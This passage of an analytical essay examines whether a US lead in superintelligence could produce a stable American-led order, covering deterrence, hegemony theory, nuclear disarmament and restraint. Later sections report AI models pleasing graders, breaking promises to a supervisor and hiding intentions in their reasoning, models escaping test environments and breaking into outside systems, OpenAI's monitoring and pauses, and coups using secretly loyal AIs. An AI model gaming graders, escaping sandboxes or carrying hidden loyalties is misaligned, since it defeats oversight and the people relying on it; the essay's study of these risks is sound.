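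Both camps cite the United States' statement that it might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja conclude that vague threats work, since nobody has taken down the American power grid. Wildeford and Delaney use the same policy to explain why China might not dare to sabotage an American AI project. The second reading seems at least as strong. If a vague nuclear threat protects power stations, Washington could extend it to data centres, and MAIM would then protect the leading country from those behind it.

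Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy like this, in which the United States would harden its AI projects, hide their progress and commit itself to massive retaliation. They call this risky, but it would keep a decisive victory possible, and they don't think it is obviously more dangerous than MAIM would be without clear agreements about red lines.

### The Manhattan Trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a balance can be stable without the threat of sabotage. Katzke and Futerman accept the two assumptions that motivate the race: that superintelligence gives its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and understand this. They argue that these assumptions make racing a terrible idea.

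If the United States gained its advantage gradually, other countries would build their own AI and keep up. The case for racing therefore depends on a sudden leap that also defeats nuclear deterrence. But a rival that saw such a leap coming would regard it as a threat to its existence and might attack first. It could limit the attack to hacking a few data centres and chip factories or hitting them with conventional missiles, and hope that the United States would rather lose its lead than escalate.

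According to Katzke and Futerman, a country could race without much risk of war only if its rivals didn't understand what was at stake, didn't know about the project, or believed they could win the race themselves. None of these conditions does much to support the case for an American race. If China doesn't understand superintelligence, it isn't racing to build it, and Amodei has made such ignorance even less likely by publishing his hope for an "eternal 1991". Hiding a project of that size is probably impossible. And if China has good reason to think it can win, the United States can't count on winning.

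Katzke and Futerman conclude that the United States and China face a trust dilemma, not a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each would prefer that both hold back, and races only because it expects the other to. If so, being able to check what the other is doing could be enough to stop the race. Katzke and Futerman think such checks would work because a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI and separate from the wider economy. That was more plausible in 2024 than it is now, because the companies closest to automating AI research are using commercial models to do it, often in the same data centres that serve their customers.

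The trap is a convincing criticism of people who hold both assumptions firmly, and most answers to it involve holding one of them less firmly. Chinese leaders might believe in superintelligence enough to compete but not enough to bomb California. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a government would need great confidence to attack over something so uncertain. They add that China might fear nuclear war more than American domination. CNAS's finding that AGI isn't yet Beijing's guiding aim also suggests a strike is unlikely for now.

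Pruet and colleagues compare two cases to show when a weaker country might attack the country in the lead. If AI's benefits arrive gradually, the weaker country loses more by attacking than by waiting. If a small step in AI suddenly brings decisive power, the weaker country may prefer to attack. Its beliefs matter as much as the facts, because a government that thinks it still has time to respond is less likely to strike first. If an American president announced that the race was almost won, that government would no longer think it had time.

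Racing would still be risky even if winning gave no decisive advantage. Mateusz considers what happens if the United States wins but only becomes much stronger than before. It might be able to defeat China and its partners in a war, but only with heavy losses, or it might negotiate from a better position but still have to compromise. Or both sides might end up with dangerous new weapons and no winner, as in the Cold War. In each case, the United States would have taken the risks of racing for permanent dominance without gaining it.

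Researchers at RAND have suggested making it less frightening to come second. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose making the systems around AI more resilient, drawing on steps that stabilised the nuclear rivalry. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with mutual restraint as an alternative to threats of preventive war. According to another RAND report, a country that loses the sprint to advanced AI could pull ahead later if it withstands the resulting accidents and disruption better than the winner does. A leader that had rushed might suffer from them first.

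### A race with no single finish line

Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defense for policy, doubts that there will be a winner. In *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, January 2026), he argues that the United States and China are competing in several areas, and that leading in one doesn't bring a lead in the others. American companies have the best models and about 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power, against roughly 10 per cent for Chinese companies. But China could do better at spreading cheap, slightly weaker AI around the world and at building AI into robots and factories. Kahl calls the likely result asymmetric bipolarity, in which each country leads in different parts of AI. An earlier article by Kahl and Mitre, *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, counts at least five races, including those to bring AI into the economy and into national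 security organisations.

Kahl describes AI in early 2026 very well. His argument is weaker against someone who expects an intelligence explosion, because superintelligence could presumably also design better robots and run better factories, extending a lead in models to everything else. The speed of that process would still depend on the industry available to build the robots. The Lowy Institute quotes the commentator Wang, who thinks China might do better once computing power stops being the main bottleneck, unless the United States produces more electricity and revives its manufacturing.

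The present gap between American and Chinese models is small. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* reports that estimates of it fell from 12–14 months to about two or three by spring 2026, even as Washington tightened its limits on chip sales. The gap might have closed faster without those limits, so this doesn't prove that they failed. Wildeford and Delaney put the gap at about six months in 2025. By December 2026 it was still only months, far short of the two-year lead that Aschenbrenner calls "healthy".

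All these figures compare public models, which companies finish some time before releasing them. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, a month after OpenAI released the comparable o1. *AI 2027* argues in a note that the real gap was longer because OpenAI had probably been working on o1 for many months. The difference between internal and public models would matter more in an intelligence explosion, when a company might keep its best models for its own research and rivals could compare their models only with its older products.

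Chips are another way to measure the lead, but smuggling makes them hard to count. In April 2025, *AI 2027* forecast that China would add computing power equal to 1.5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips in the year to mid-2026. It expected smugglers to supply 30 per cent of this, Huawei just over half and legal imports the rest. Legal imports may have become more important since then, because in December 2025 President Trump decided to allow the sale of Nvidia's H200, then the company's second most powerful AI chip, to approved Chinese customers. *The Myth of the AI Race* explains that the administration hoped to earn money for American companies and strengthen American technical standards without endangering the American lead.

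Chinese companies can also narrow the gap by distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. They need only access to a product that is on sale, so they can do this without spying or stealing files. An American company could prevent most of it by keeping its best model to itself, but it would then lose the revenue that pays for its chips, and the United States would lose much of the foreign market share that David Sacks regards as winning the race.

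## Whether other states would accept a US-led order

Even with a lasting lead, the United States would have to deal with about 190 other countries. In the plans for an American-led order, allies join it, China stops competing, and the smaller nuclear powers accept it. Political scientists have debated since the 1970s how countries respond when one is much stronger than the rest. Their best test case is the period after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991.

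### The case for a single leader

According to hegemonic stability theory, the world economy works best when one country dominates it. The economist Charles Kindleberger developed the idea in 1973 to explain why the Great Depression was so severe. He argued that Britain had kept the world economy stable before the First World War but no longer could, while the United States was able to but didn't want to. *A Really Big Question* (Cohen, 2008) lists the leader's jobs: buying other countries' goods, lending more when times are bad, and providing emergency money in a crisis. Every country benefits from the resulting stability, even if it contributes nothing, so most would rather let another country provide it.

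Kindleberger, who had worked on the Marshall Plan, imagined a generous leader. The political scientists Robert Gilpin and Stephen Krasner imagined a selfish one, which might force markets open for its own security or threaten to cut off trade unless others shared the costs. Gilpin also thought the order would last only until a rising country stood to gain more than it would lose by changing the rules. The theory later went out of fashion. It had assumed that American power was in steep decline, which Cohen writes was largely untrue.

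Aschenbrenner's and Amodei's offers to share the benefits of AI resemble Kindleberger's version. But the owner of an AI can cut a country off from it, while it is much harder to exclude a country from the benefits of a stable world economy. The leader can therefore charge for access or attach political conditions, as Gilpin and Krasner would expect. Protection from a rogue superintelligence fits Kindleberger's version better, because the United States could hardly protect itself without protecting everyone else. Other countries might be glad to let the United States provide this protection, as long as it didn't involve inspecting them.

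### Balancing against the strongest

In *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000), the political scientist Kenneth Waltz called unipolarity the least durable arrangement of power. He argued that a dominant country takes on too many tasks abroad and weakens itself. Even if it behaves well, weaker countries can't be sure that it always will, so they arm themselves or form alliances against it. Political scientists call this balancing, and European countries used it against Louis XIV, Napoleon and Hitler. Waltz saw signs that balancing was starting again, and warned that NATO's expansion was pushing Russia towards China.

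Waltz admitted that his theory couldn't predict when the balance of power would return, which makes it hard to test. He also described an exception, in which European governments had accepted American leadership for decades, partly because the United States was far away. He quotes a European diplomat as saying, "We can agree on U.S. leadership, but not on one of our own." The United States would no longer feel far away if an American superintelligence monitored every large data centre in Europe.

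Wohlforth (1999), in *The Stability of a Unipolar World*, argued that unipolarity was durable and peaceful. He thought the United States was too strong for anyone to try to match, and that the main danger was Americans losing interest in the rest of the world. The argument about durability continues. In 2023 he and Stephen Brooks still placed the United States "safely above China", while Shifrinson (2023), in *The Long Unipolar Moment?*, disagreed.

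Both sides were partly right. No grand coalition formed against the United States, but China grew much stronger by itself and Russia moved closer to it. This took about 30 years. Countries that feared an American superintelligence would not have that long, since their efforts might be useless once the United States had won. They would have to balance against it during the race, when Washington would most want them to stay calm.

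### Was the American peace peaceful?

Wohlforth's argument was mainly about great powers, which had stopped fighting each other. Nuno Monteiro, in *Unrest Assured* (2011), looked at the wars between the United States and much weaker countries. From 1990 to 2011 the United States was at war in 13 of 22 years (59 per cent), in Kuwait, Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq. Great powers spent an average of 16 per cent of their years at war during the Cold War and 18 per cent between 1816 and 1945.

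Wohlforth (2012) replied in *Article Review 17* that the period since 1990 had been the most peaceful on record by almost any other measure, including a person's chance of dying in organised violence. He called Monteiro's figures "a very convoluted way to say 'Iraq and Afghanistan'".

The Cold War average also includes the Soviet Union, which fought few wars against other states. The United States alone was fighting in Korea or Vietnam in about 13 of those 44 years, or 30 per cent, so its own rate roughly doubled after 1990. That is still a large increase. Both authors can be right, because the United States went to war more often while fewer people died in wars worldwide. (Wohlforth was writing before the worst of the wars in Syria, Ethiopia and Ukraine, which have made the period look less exceptional.)

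Monteiro's explanation for these wars applies well to AI. In a unipolar world, a country on bad terms with the United States has no other great power to protect it. After the Gulf War, Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, complained, "We don't have a patron anymore." Such a country's best protection is a nuclear weapon, and the United States may start a preventive war to stop it from getting one. North Korea hurried to get the bomb after Washington took a more aggressive line in late 2001. Under an American AI order, such countries would have the same reason to want their own superintelligence, and the United States would have a reason to attack them for trying to build one.

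Countries that already had nuclear weapons had less to fear because they could deter an American attack. They could therefore accept American leadership and enjoy the trade that came with it. In *Theory of Unipolar Politics* (2014), Monteiro concluded that American dominance could last in a nuclear world if the United States stayed militarily engaged and accommodated its rivals' economic growth, although conflict would be frequent.

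The biggest problem with using 1991 as a model is that other states might not accept a US-led order. China and Russia put up with American dominance while they could still destroy American cities. A decisive US strategic advantage would remove that ability, so Amodei's "eternal 1991" would lack one of the main things that made the original tolerable to them. Keeping advanced chips from China is also hard to describe as accommodating its growth.

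### Coercion without followers

Aschenbrenner argues for what he calls "AGI realism", the view that superintelligence is a matter of national security, that America must lead, and that it must not mess up. Critics in the effective altruism movement reply that securing one nation may not secure the world, and that winning an arms race would not by itself bring hegemony. A hegemon also needs economic influence, alliances that both sides find useful, and the ability to provide things others rely on, such as safe shipping routes.

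The critics add that most wars are limited, so the stronger side uses only part of its strength. Their main evidence is Afghanistan. The American economy is almost 1,200 times as large as Afghanistan's, and the United States spent $2.3 trillion on the war, about 100 times what Afghanistan produces in a year. American forces left in 2021, and the Taliban returned to power. The critics accept that the United States would probably have won an all-out war, perhaps for less money, but it was never willing to fight one.

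The United States often failed to get its way even in the 1990s. It withdrew from Somalia, did little about Russia's war in Chechnya, and could not stop India and Pakistan from testing nuclear weapons in 1998. The nuclear tests are the most relevant failure, because a US-led order would have to stop other countries from acquiring advanced AI, which they might want even more than nuclear weapons.

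A country that relies on threats can also lead others to unite against it. Some governments would give up much prosperity to stay independent, and friendly ones may change sides when a partner becomes too powerful. China was the Soviet Union's ally in the 1950s and its enemy by the end of the 1960s.

One reply is that superintelligence would make coercion easy, as the dominance doctrine described by Amadori and colleagues assumes. If robots did the fighting, voters would have fewer casualties to object to. The aim is also more modest than it was in Afghanistan, because the United States could destroy a data centre without having to govern the country around it. In Afghanistan, it removed the Taliban government in about two months but then spent 20 years failing to build a lasting replacement.

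Iraq is a better test of this narrower aim. After the Gulf War, United Nations inspectors oversaw the end of Iraq's nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. They left in 1998 after Iraq stopped cooperating, and in 2003 the United States invaded to remove weapons that turned out not to exist. Coercion had worked, but the US government couldn't tell. Superintelligent surveillance might prevent such a mistake, but the United States would need it in every country for as long as the order lasted.

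The critics don't think anyone should be confident that the American advantage would be so large. They also worry that force might become the United States' only remaining influence, so that AI safety everywhere would depend on the threat of war. The argument that coercion would be easy answers the example of Afghanistan well, because Afghanistan could not hit back at American cities, but it is much weaker for countries that can.

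### From anarchy to hierarchy

A large enough advantage would change the kind of system these theories describe. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that superintelligence could take international relations "from anarchy to hierarchy". Under anarchy, no authority stands above the states, so a weak country can refuse a strong one's demands, which it can't do in a hierarchy. Monteiro likewise says that his theory would stop applying if one state could control how all the others behaved abroad. The 1990s would then be a poor guide to what followed, and ancient empires such as Rome might be a better one.

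The three risks in the title are that the United States loses the race, that the race causes a war, and that people lose control of the AI. In the third case, a superintelligence "might itself become the hierarch", and Americans would be in the same position as everyone else.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that the United States could reach the top of a hierarchy peacefully. Aschenbrenner's plan works only if China doesn't attack while the United States pulls ahead. After that, the United States must either intimidate China into accepting US rules or disarm it and overthrow its government without unacceptable losses. Rendall and colleagues call this "a tall order".

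They also doubt that China would risk nuclear war over research that looks harmless, at least while Chinese leaders can dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and an obvious intelligence explosion would give China a stronger reason to do the same. A late American offer would reach Beijing when the explosion was already obvious.

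Rendall and colleagues see little sign that China is racing yet, and would rather not provoke it. They want the United States to share what it learns about alignment, because no country gains when a rival loses control of its AI. The United States did something similar during the Cold War, when it told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that make it harder to use a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Such sharing doesn't require anyone to accept American leadership, so it could begin long before the two countries agreed on anything else.

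### Eight other nuclear arsenals

The nuclear powers besides the United States are China, Russia, Britain, France, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Monteiro considers all eight able to deter an American attack. To have no military equal in any meaningful sense, the United States has to buy out these arsenals, defend against them or destroy them.

The gentlest method would be a buy-out, in which a country would give up its weapons in return for a guarantee of its sovereignty and a larger share of the new wealth than similar countries without such weapons would get. The country would have to trust a promise that the United States could break once the weapons were gone, and recent history is discouraging. Ukraine gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory in the 1990s after Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders, but Russia invaded in 2014 and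 again in 2022. Libya ended its nuclear programme in 2003, and in 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow its leader.

Friendly governments might refuse too. Waltz recalls that Western Europeans began to doubt in the 1950s that the United States would risk its own cities to defend theirs. France built a bomb partly for that reason. A French president who gave up the bomb would depend entirely on whoever controlled the American superintelligence.

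Missile defence would be meant to make the arsenals useless while leaving them in place. The shield would need to be almost perfect. If Russia launched 1,500 warheads and the shield stopped 99 per cent, 15 would still get through. Rivals would also look for ways around it. After the United States left the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002, Russia developed gliding warheads and a nuclear-powered torpedo designed to evade such defences.

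Interceptors can't stop a disease either, and advances in science may let even small countries build biological weapons. Some people who think about AI defence have suggested that everyone could live in large, comfortable bunkers for a while, or that governments could inject the whole population with protective nanobots. It is hard to imagine politicians campaigning on either proposal. Voters would probably ask why their government didn't shut down the foreign weapons programme instead, and the debate would then be about whether to use force.

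Forced disarmament would require the United States to disable every weapon before anyone could fire it, including those on submarines and mobile launchers. It would probably have to strike several countries at once, because an attack on one would warn the others. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome the available countermeasures. They also warn that countries losing ground might hand launch decisions to machines, for which the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. An American president would have to rely on an AI's assurance that it had found every weapon. If it had missed any, American cities and allies within range could be hit in retaliation, whether or not those allies had agreed to the attack.

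The United States would most likely offer generous terms to countries that accept a US-led order and use force against those that don't. The threat of force might make some countries accept, but it would also give them good reason to doubt that the United States would leave them alone once they had disarmed. The United States could instead let every country keep its weapons, as it did after 1991, but then a nuclear-armed country could turn away American inspectors and continue its own AI research.

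### What Beijing would be agreeing to

Friedman argues that there may be no deal that both China and the United States could accept. If an agreement preserved a decisive American advantage, Beijing would see it as "technologically enforced containment". If it gave China access to American algorithms and time to catch up, Washington would reject it. Both countries could fear uncontrolled AI and still disagree about who should keep the lead. Friedman thinks Chinese leaders might fully understand the dangers and still prefer a weaker AI that they controlled, because the Communist Party considers technological self-reliance essential to its security.

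This probably goes too far. War would be terrible for both countries, so some agreement should exist that both would prefer to fighting. An agreement that the stronger country would keep is harder to find. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) suggest making the deal before anyone knows who will win. The United States and China would each promise, if they won, to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. They argue that a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's power and resources is worth more to a country than a 20 per cent chance of getting everything. Once a country has won, it no longer has an incentive to share.

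Such a deal is easiest when the two sides agree about their chances. If each thinks it has a 70 per cent chance of winning, shares that matched their expectations would add up to 140 per cent, so they could agree only if fear of losing everything made them settle for much less. AI makes such disagreement likely because, as Rendall and colleagues point out, nobody can count it the way they count planes or missiles.

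Someone would also have to hold the winner to its promise. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) explores AI chips that could enforce international agreements. The chips might enforce a balance of power, so that no country could get too far ahead, or they might only guarantee each country's sovereignty, which would let the leader keep its lead. A guaranteed balance is more likely to satisfy everyone, but the leading country would have to give up the most, so it may try hard to offer guarantees of sovereignty instead. Both ideas are speculative. Aschenbrenner's promise of noninterference would also be a guarantee of sovereignty, but without chips to enforce it.

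### Middle powers

In 2026, many countries were trying to depend less on both the United States and China. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* lists the European Union, the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea. Each hopes to become strong in some part of the industry, such as chips, data centres, energy or skilled workers. Their governments talk of "AI sovereignty", meaning national control over the technology from chips to models. They also hope that using AI widely in their economies will matter at least as much as inventing it.

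These countries are far behind. In May 2025, countries other than the United States and China had only about 10 per cent of the world's capacity in large AI computing clusters between them. Segal thinks sovereignty may be a "pipe dream" for them. If AI learns to improve itself quickly, they may never catch up.

Weaker states would lose a lot by refusing an American order, but their weakness also gives them reasons to dislike one. Segal notes that technology companies could cut a weaker state off from their models or computing power during a dispute over taxes or regulation. He also warns that if Washington politicises its relations with its own AI companies, foreign partners may lose trust in American technology and adopt it more slowly. The Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply chain risk shows why they might worry, since a government that will do this to one of its own leading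 companies could also use those companies against another country.

Some middle powers have more leverage than their share of computing power suggests, because the chip industry depends on them. Friedman expects Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and others to bargain over exemptions, security guarantees and access to technology before joining any international AI agreement.

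## Whether the victor would show restraint and its AIs would obey

A country that joined a US-led order would depend on two things it couldn't control. The American AIs would have to obey their government, and the government would have to want something other countries could live with. Aschenbrenner's and Amodei's plans need both conditions, which are hard to combine because an AI that obeys every order removes one of the main reasons for rulers to show restraint.

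### Why a race weakens control

Hurrying leaves less time for testing, but Katzke and Futerman see a deeper problem, which is that the rapid progress needed for a decisive American victory would also make the winning AI harder to control. A superintelligence could dominate the world only by outmatching every army and every other advanced AI, so the case for racing depends on a sudden leap in ability. But a method that controls one model may fail on a successor many times as capable, and progress that fast would leave developers little time to find out.

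A government might still think the gamble worthwhile. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States believes it has a 90 per cent chance of controlling a superintelligence. It also believes that if it holds back, China has a 20 per cent chance of building one, which it considers as bad as losing control of its own. A government that cared only about national survival would accept the 10 per cent risk to avoid the 20 per cent one. However, racing raises the first risk by cutting into safety work, and it may raise the second by persuading China to race. An agreement that brought the chance of a Chinese superintelligence below 10 per cent would reverse the decision.

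Testing also gets harder as AIs become more capable, because testers are less able to judge the answers. Developers partly compensate by reading a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions. But Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites research, some of it from Anthropic, showing that this reasoning doesn't always reflect a model's real goals. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had designed its training to make models less likely to hide their intentions.

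### Models that please their grader

Even a model that passes every test may be behaving well for the wrong reason. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores a model's answers, and training strengthens whatever scored well. The model may learn to do what its developers intended or to work out what the grader rewards. In one test, a user asked a model for a random odd number, and the model answered 4 when a stray piece of data suggested that a grader rewarded even numbers.

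Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, tested for this tendency systematically in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026). They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training, and trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that graders reward one style of code while users or OpenAI's leaders prefer another. The other copy learned the reverse. If both copies wrote in the style they had learned graders reward, the model gave more weight to graders' preferences than to those of users or OpenAI's leaders. Versions from late in the run favored the graders' preferred style more than early ones did.

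The same happened with honesty. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then couldn't finish without it. The late version's decision to keep its promise depended heavily on whether it thought the grader rewarded honesty or finishing the task, while this belief made little difference to the early version.

o3 is an old model by now, and the versions in the study lacked the safety training that companies give models before release. Højmark and colleagues doubt that such training would solve the problem, though. An aligned model and a grader-pleasing one can look identical while a grader is watching, so punishing bad behaviour may only teach the model more about what graders reward. High scores on alignment tests would then say little about how it would behave elsewhere.

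Højmark and colleagues also warn that a grader-pleasing model might behave differently once the grader has no power over it. Today a company can retrain a model or switch it off. If AIs ran the American armed forces and had just disarmed every other country, the company might no longer be able to do either, so years of good behaviour before the victory would be weak evidence of how the AIs would behave afterwards.

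### OpenAI's pauses

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic's models also gained unauthorised access to outside systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), although Anthropic had accidentally given them an internet connection. OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold while it studied smaller ones. It explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

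On 20 September, a model OpenAI was training reached the live internet when it was supposed to search only a stored copy of the web. OpenAI's safety case, an evidence-based argument that the work was safe, had assumed the model could not get online, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI stopped the run and then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models. It later reported that the pause had ended on 1 October.

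The September model went beyond its limits while working on a search task. This is a milder failure than the one in *AI 2027* because the model was not trying to seize power. But a military AI that went beyond its limits while trying to carry out its orders could start a war.

It is encouraging that OpenAI stopped and said it expected to pause again, but the pause lasted less than two weeks, at a time when the best Chinese models were months behind. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, stopping means that OpenBrain loses its entire lead.

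President Trump's reaction was less encouraging. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that he agreed with Xi Jinping that week to share information about AI dangers. But he also said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was leading China "by a lot" and would keep it that way. Aschenbrenner and Amodei both expect a large lead to give the United States time for safety work, whereas Trump treated what he considered a large lead as a reason to keep going.

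OpenAI's new monitoring system is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of suspicious activity. If staff can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes, they must pause the work. At the speeds Amodei expects of powerful AI, each copy could do 10 to 100 hours' worth of human work before anyone stopped it.

The events of 2026 show that the leading companies can't yet guarantee obedience from systems much weaker than superintelligence, though they don't show that superintelligence would disobey. The plans for an American victory leave only a few years to learn how to guarantee obedience.

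### Rulers who no longer need people

*AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 report from the research group Forethought, explains why obedient AIs could be dangerous too. Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. When Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in August 1991, their coup collapsed within three days, partly because elite troops wouldn't storm the Russian parliament. Soldiers' disobedience thus helped to save a democratic movement in the year that Amodei's "eternal 1991" is named after. If AIs did the fighting and administration, a ruler could do without people who might refuse.

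Forethought describes several routes to a coup. A president could openly make military AIs loyal to himself and present this as ordinary discipline. An executive or official could build a secret loyalty into AIs, which would pass it on to their successors. Some members of the Oversight Committee in *AI 2027* are tempted to do this. Or a small group could keep the strongest AI to itself and use it to develop weapons, hack its opponents' systems and plan better than anyone who might stop it.

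The need for human cooperation has also limited how countries treat each other. Around 1900, the Indian Civil Service had only about 1,000 senior officials to govern more than 200 million people, so Britain relied on Indian clerks, police and soldiers. Gandhi's non-cooperation campaigns were powerful because Indians could withdraw this help. In Vietnam, the United States needed conscripts, and opposition to the draft made it harder to continue the war. A country with robot soldiers and AI administrators could rule others without local helpers or recruits.

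Other countries would also have to worry about who controlled the US government, because a group that had seized power unconstitutionally would be unlikely to feel bound by a predecessor's promise of noninterference.

Someone who seizes power this way also becomes dependent on the AIs. In the LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter argued that a human coup would make it very easy for misaligned AIs to take power, because the plotters would have to trust the AIs and couldn't easily use people to control them. The same applies to any government that replaces its soldiers with AIs, even if it came to power legally, because the soldiers who might have refused its orders might also have stopped an AI that went wrong.

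Forethought proposes rules that forbid AIs from helping with coups, independent checks for secret loyalties, and security strict enough to stop a company's own executives from tampering with its models. It also proposes that several independent groups have access to the strongest AI and that legislatures oversee the leading projects. These measures are sensible, but they mostly protect Americans from a small group of other Americans. If Congress and the president agreed to coerce another country, that would not be a coup, so an AI that refused to help with coups could still take part. Sharing the strongest AI would protect foreigners only if some of the groups that received it were foreign.

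### How winning could hurt the winner

Katzke and Futerman argue that an American victory could destroy the democracy it was meant to defend. The few people who controlled the superintelligence would have the same decisive advantage over other Americans as over foreigners, and they would have gained it through a fast, secret project closed to public debate. Katzke and Futerman think the best outcome might then be a kind of enlightened despotism, which would undermine the moral case for an American victory. Amodei has conceded part of this argument, warning that democracies could turn AI against their own citizens.

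Another argument against racing predicts disaster for the United States even if its AI is obedient and in good hands. The argument uses a hypothetical in which China is ahead. China's public models are about six months better than America's, informants report that far stronger ones are nearly finished, and Beijing refuses to negotiate. Congress believes that the United States could still win a war today but would have no chance against a superintelligence, so it demands that China stop and prepares a nuclear strike in case China refuses. If American politicians might reason this way, Chinese leaders might too, so the country closest to winning would become the most likely target of a nuclear attack.

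Like the Manhattan Trap, this argument places the harm just before the victory. It also shows why good intentions wouldn't help. Chinese leaders couldn't inspect the American government's motives, so a trustworthy government would look much like an untrustworthy one to them, and they would have no way to recover if they judged wrongly.

The argument probably overstates how readily governments start wars to prevent a future danger. In 1963 and 1964, American officials seriously considered attacking China's nuclear facilities before it could test a bomb, but decided against it, even though China had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. But a Chinese atomic bomb did not threaten to make the American arsenal useless, as a superintelligence might do to China's.

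The proposed alternative is a worldwide halt, with the United States making the first binding commitments. Enforcing it would probably still require the threat of nuclear war, but countries would have years to set up inspections and settle disputes before anyone had to decide whether to carry out the threat.

### Japan and Germany after 1945

The best historical evidence for American restraint comes from the years after the Second World War. In 1945 the United States had roughly half of the world's industrial production and the only atomic bombs. Japan and Germany had surrendered unconditionally, and the Americans could have ruled or plundered them for decades. Instead, they helped set up elected governments and rebuild both economies. Japan regained its sovereignty in 1952 and West Germany in 1955. Both became rich, and their companies competed with American ones.

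This supports the assumption, because it shows that a democracy can have overwhelming power over its enemies and give most of it back. But Washington's first plans for Germany were much harsher. In September 1944 Roosevelt briefly endorsed a proposal by his treasury secretary, Henry Morgenthau, to strip the country of its heavy industry. In 1945 American commanders had orders not to help the German economy recover. Washington replaced those orders in 1947, after deciding that Western Europe couldn't recover without German industry and that it wanted strong partners against the Soviet Union. The same rivalry made it more generous towards Japan.

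The Americans also needed local people. Their officials in Japan worked through the existing civil service and kept the emperor on his throne. American soldiers wanted to go home, and in January 1946 thousands of them demonstrated in Manila and elsewhere because the army was taking too long to send them. American forces shrank from about 12 million in 1945 to about 1.5 million in 1947.

A victor with superintelligence would have no rival to win allies against, no need for foreign civil servants and no soldiers eager to go home. It might still be generous out of principle, or because it would give up so little by doing so. But American conduct elsewhere suggests that principle alone was not always enough. While West Germany was regaining its independence, the CIA helped to overthrow the governments of Iran in 1953 and Guatemala in 1954. The postwar occupations show that American restraint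 is possible, but they are much weaker evidence that it would survive without the pressures that encouraged it.

### AIs that follow the law

If a ruler no longer needs human soldiers, AIs could refuse illegal orders in their place. Katzke and Futerman suggest that a superintelligence would have to follow moral or constitutional principles that outrank its operators' instructions. This would be a better safeguard than trusting each president, because every copy of the AI could refuse the same orders, and no general could bribe or threaten it.

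The choice of law matters a great deal, because an AI that followed only American law might refuse to spy on people in Ohio but agree to spy on people in Belgium. American law protects Americans from the government much more than it protects everyone else. In 2020 the Supreme Court reaffirmed that foreigners outside American territory have no rights under the Constitution. American courts also let a new act of Congress override an older treaty.

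International law would offer other countries more protection. The United Nations Charter forbids the use of force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval, so an AI that followed it would probably refuse to disarm China by surprise. This could greatly reassure Beijing, but it would also remove much of the military threat behind Amodei's plan. An American president who had spent trillions on superintelligence would also have to accept an AI that might protect China by refusing an order.

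Other countries would also need a way to check that the AI had these rules and that nobody could retrain it after the victory. They would be relying on the same tests that a model can pass by pleasing its graders. Law-following AI is still only a research goal, which limits how much it supports the hope of restraint. It could justify much more confidence if foreign inspectors could examine the AI and several countries had to approve any change to its rules.

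Even an AI that followed every law might not prevent domination. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) tentatively suggests that the leading country could gain a decisive advantage through economic growth alone, without attacking anyone, if growth kept speeding up. Suppose an economy doubles in a year, doubles again in six months and again in three, and a rival of the same initial size starts along the same path a year later. The leader's economy would be twice the size of the rival's after 12 months and nearly five times its size after 21. The rival could catch up when the leader reached physical limits, unless the leader had already bought or claimed most of the resources they both needed.

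Much of this could happen through voluntary trade. American companies might build robot factories in Europe or India, pay for the land, obey local laws and make their hosts richer, while Americans kept most of the profits and all the best AI. Governments could keep the companies out, but their economies would then fall even further behind.
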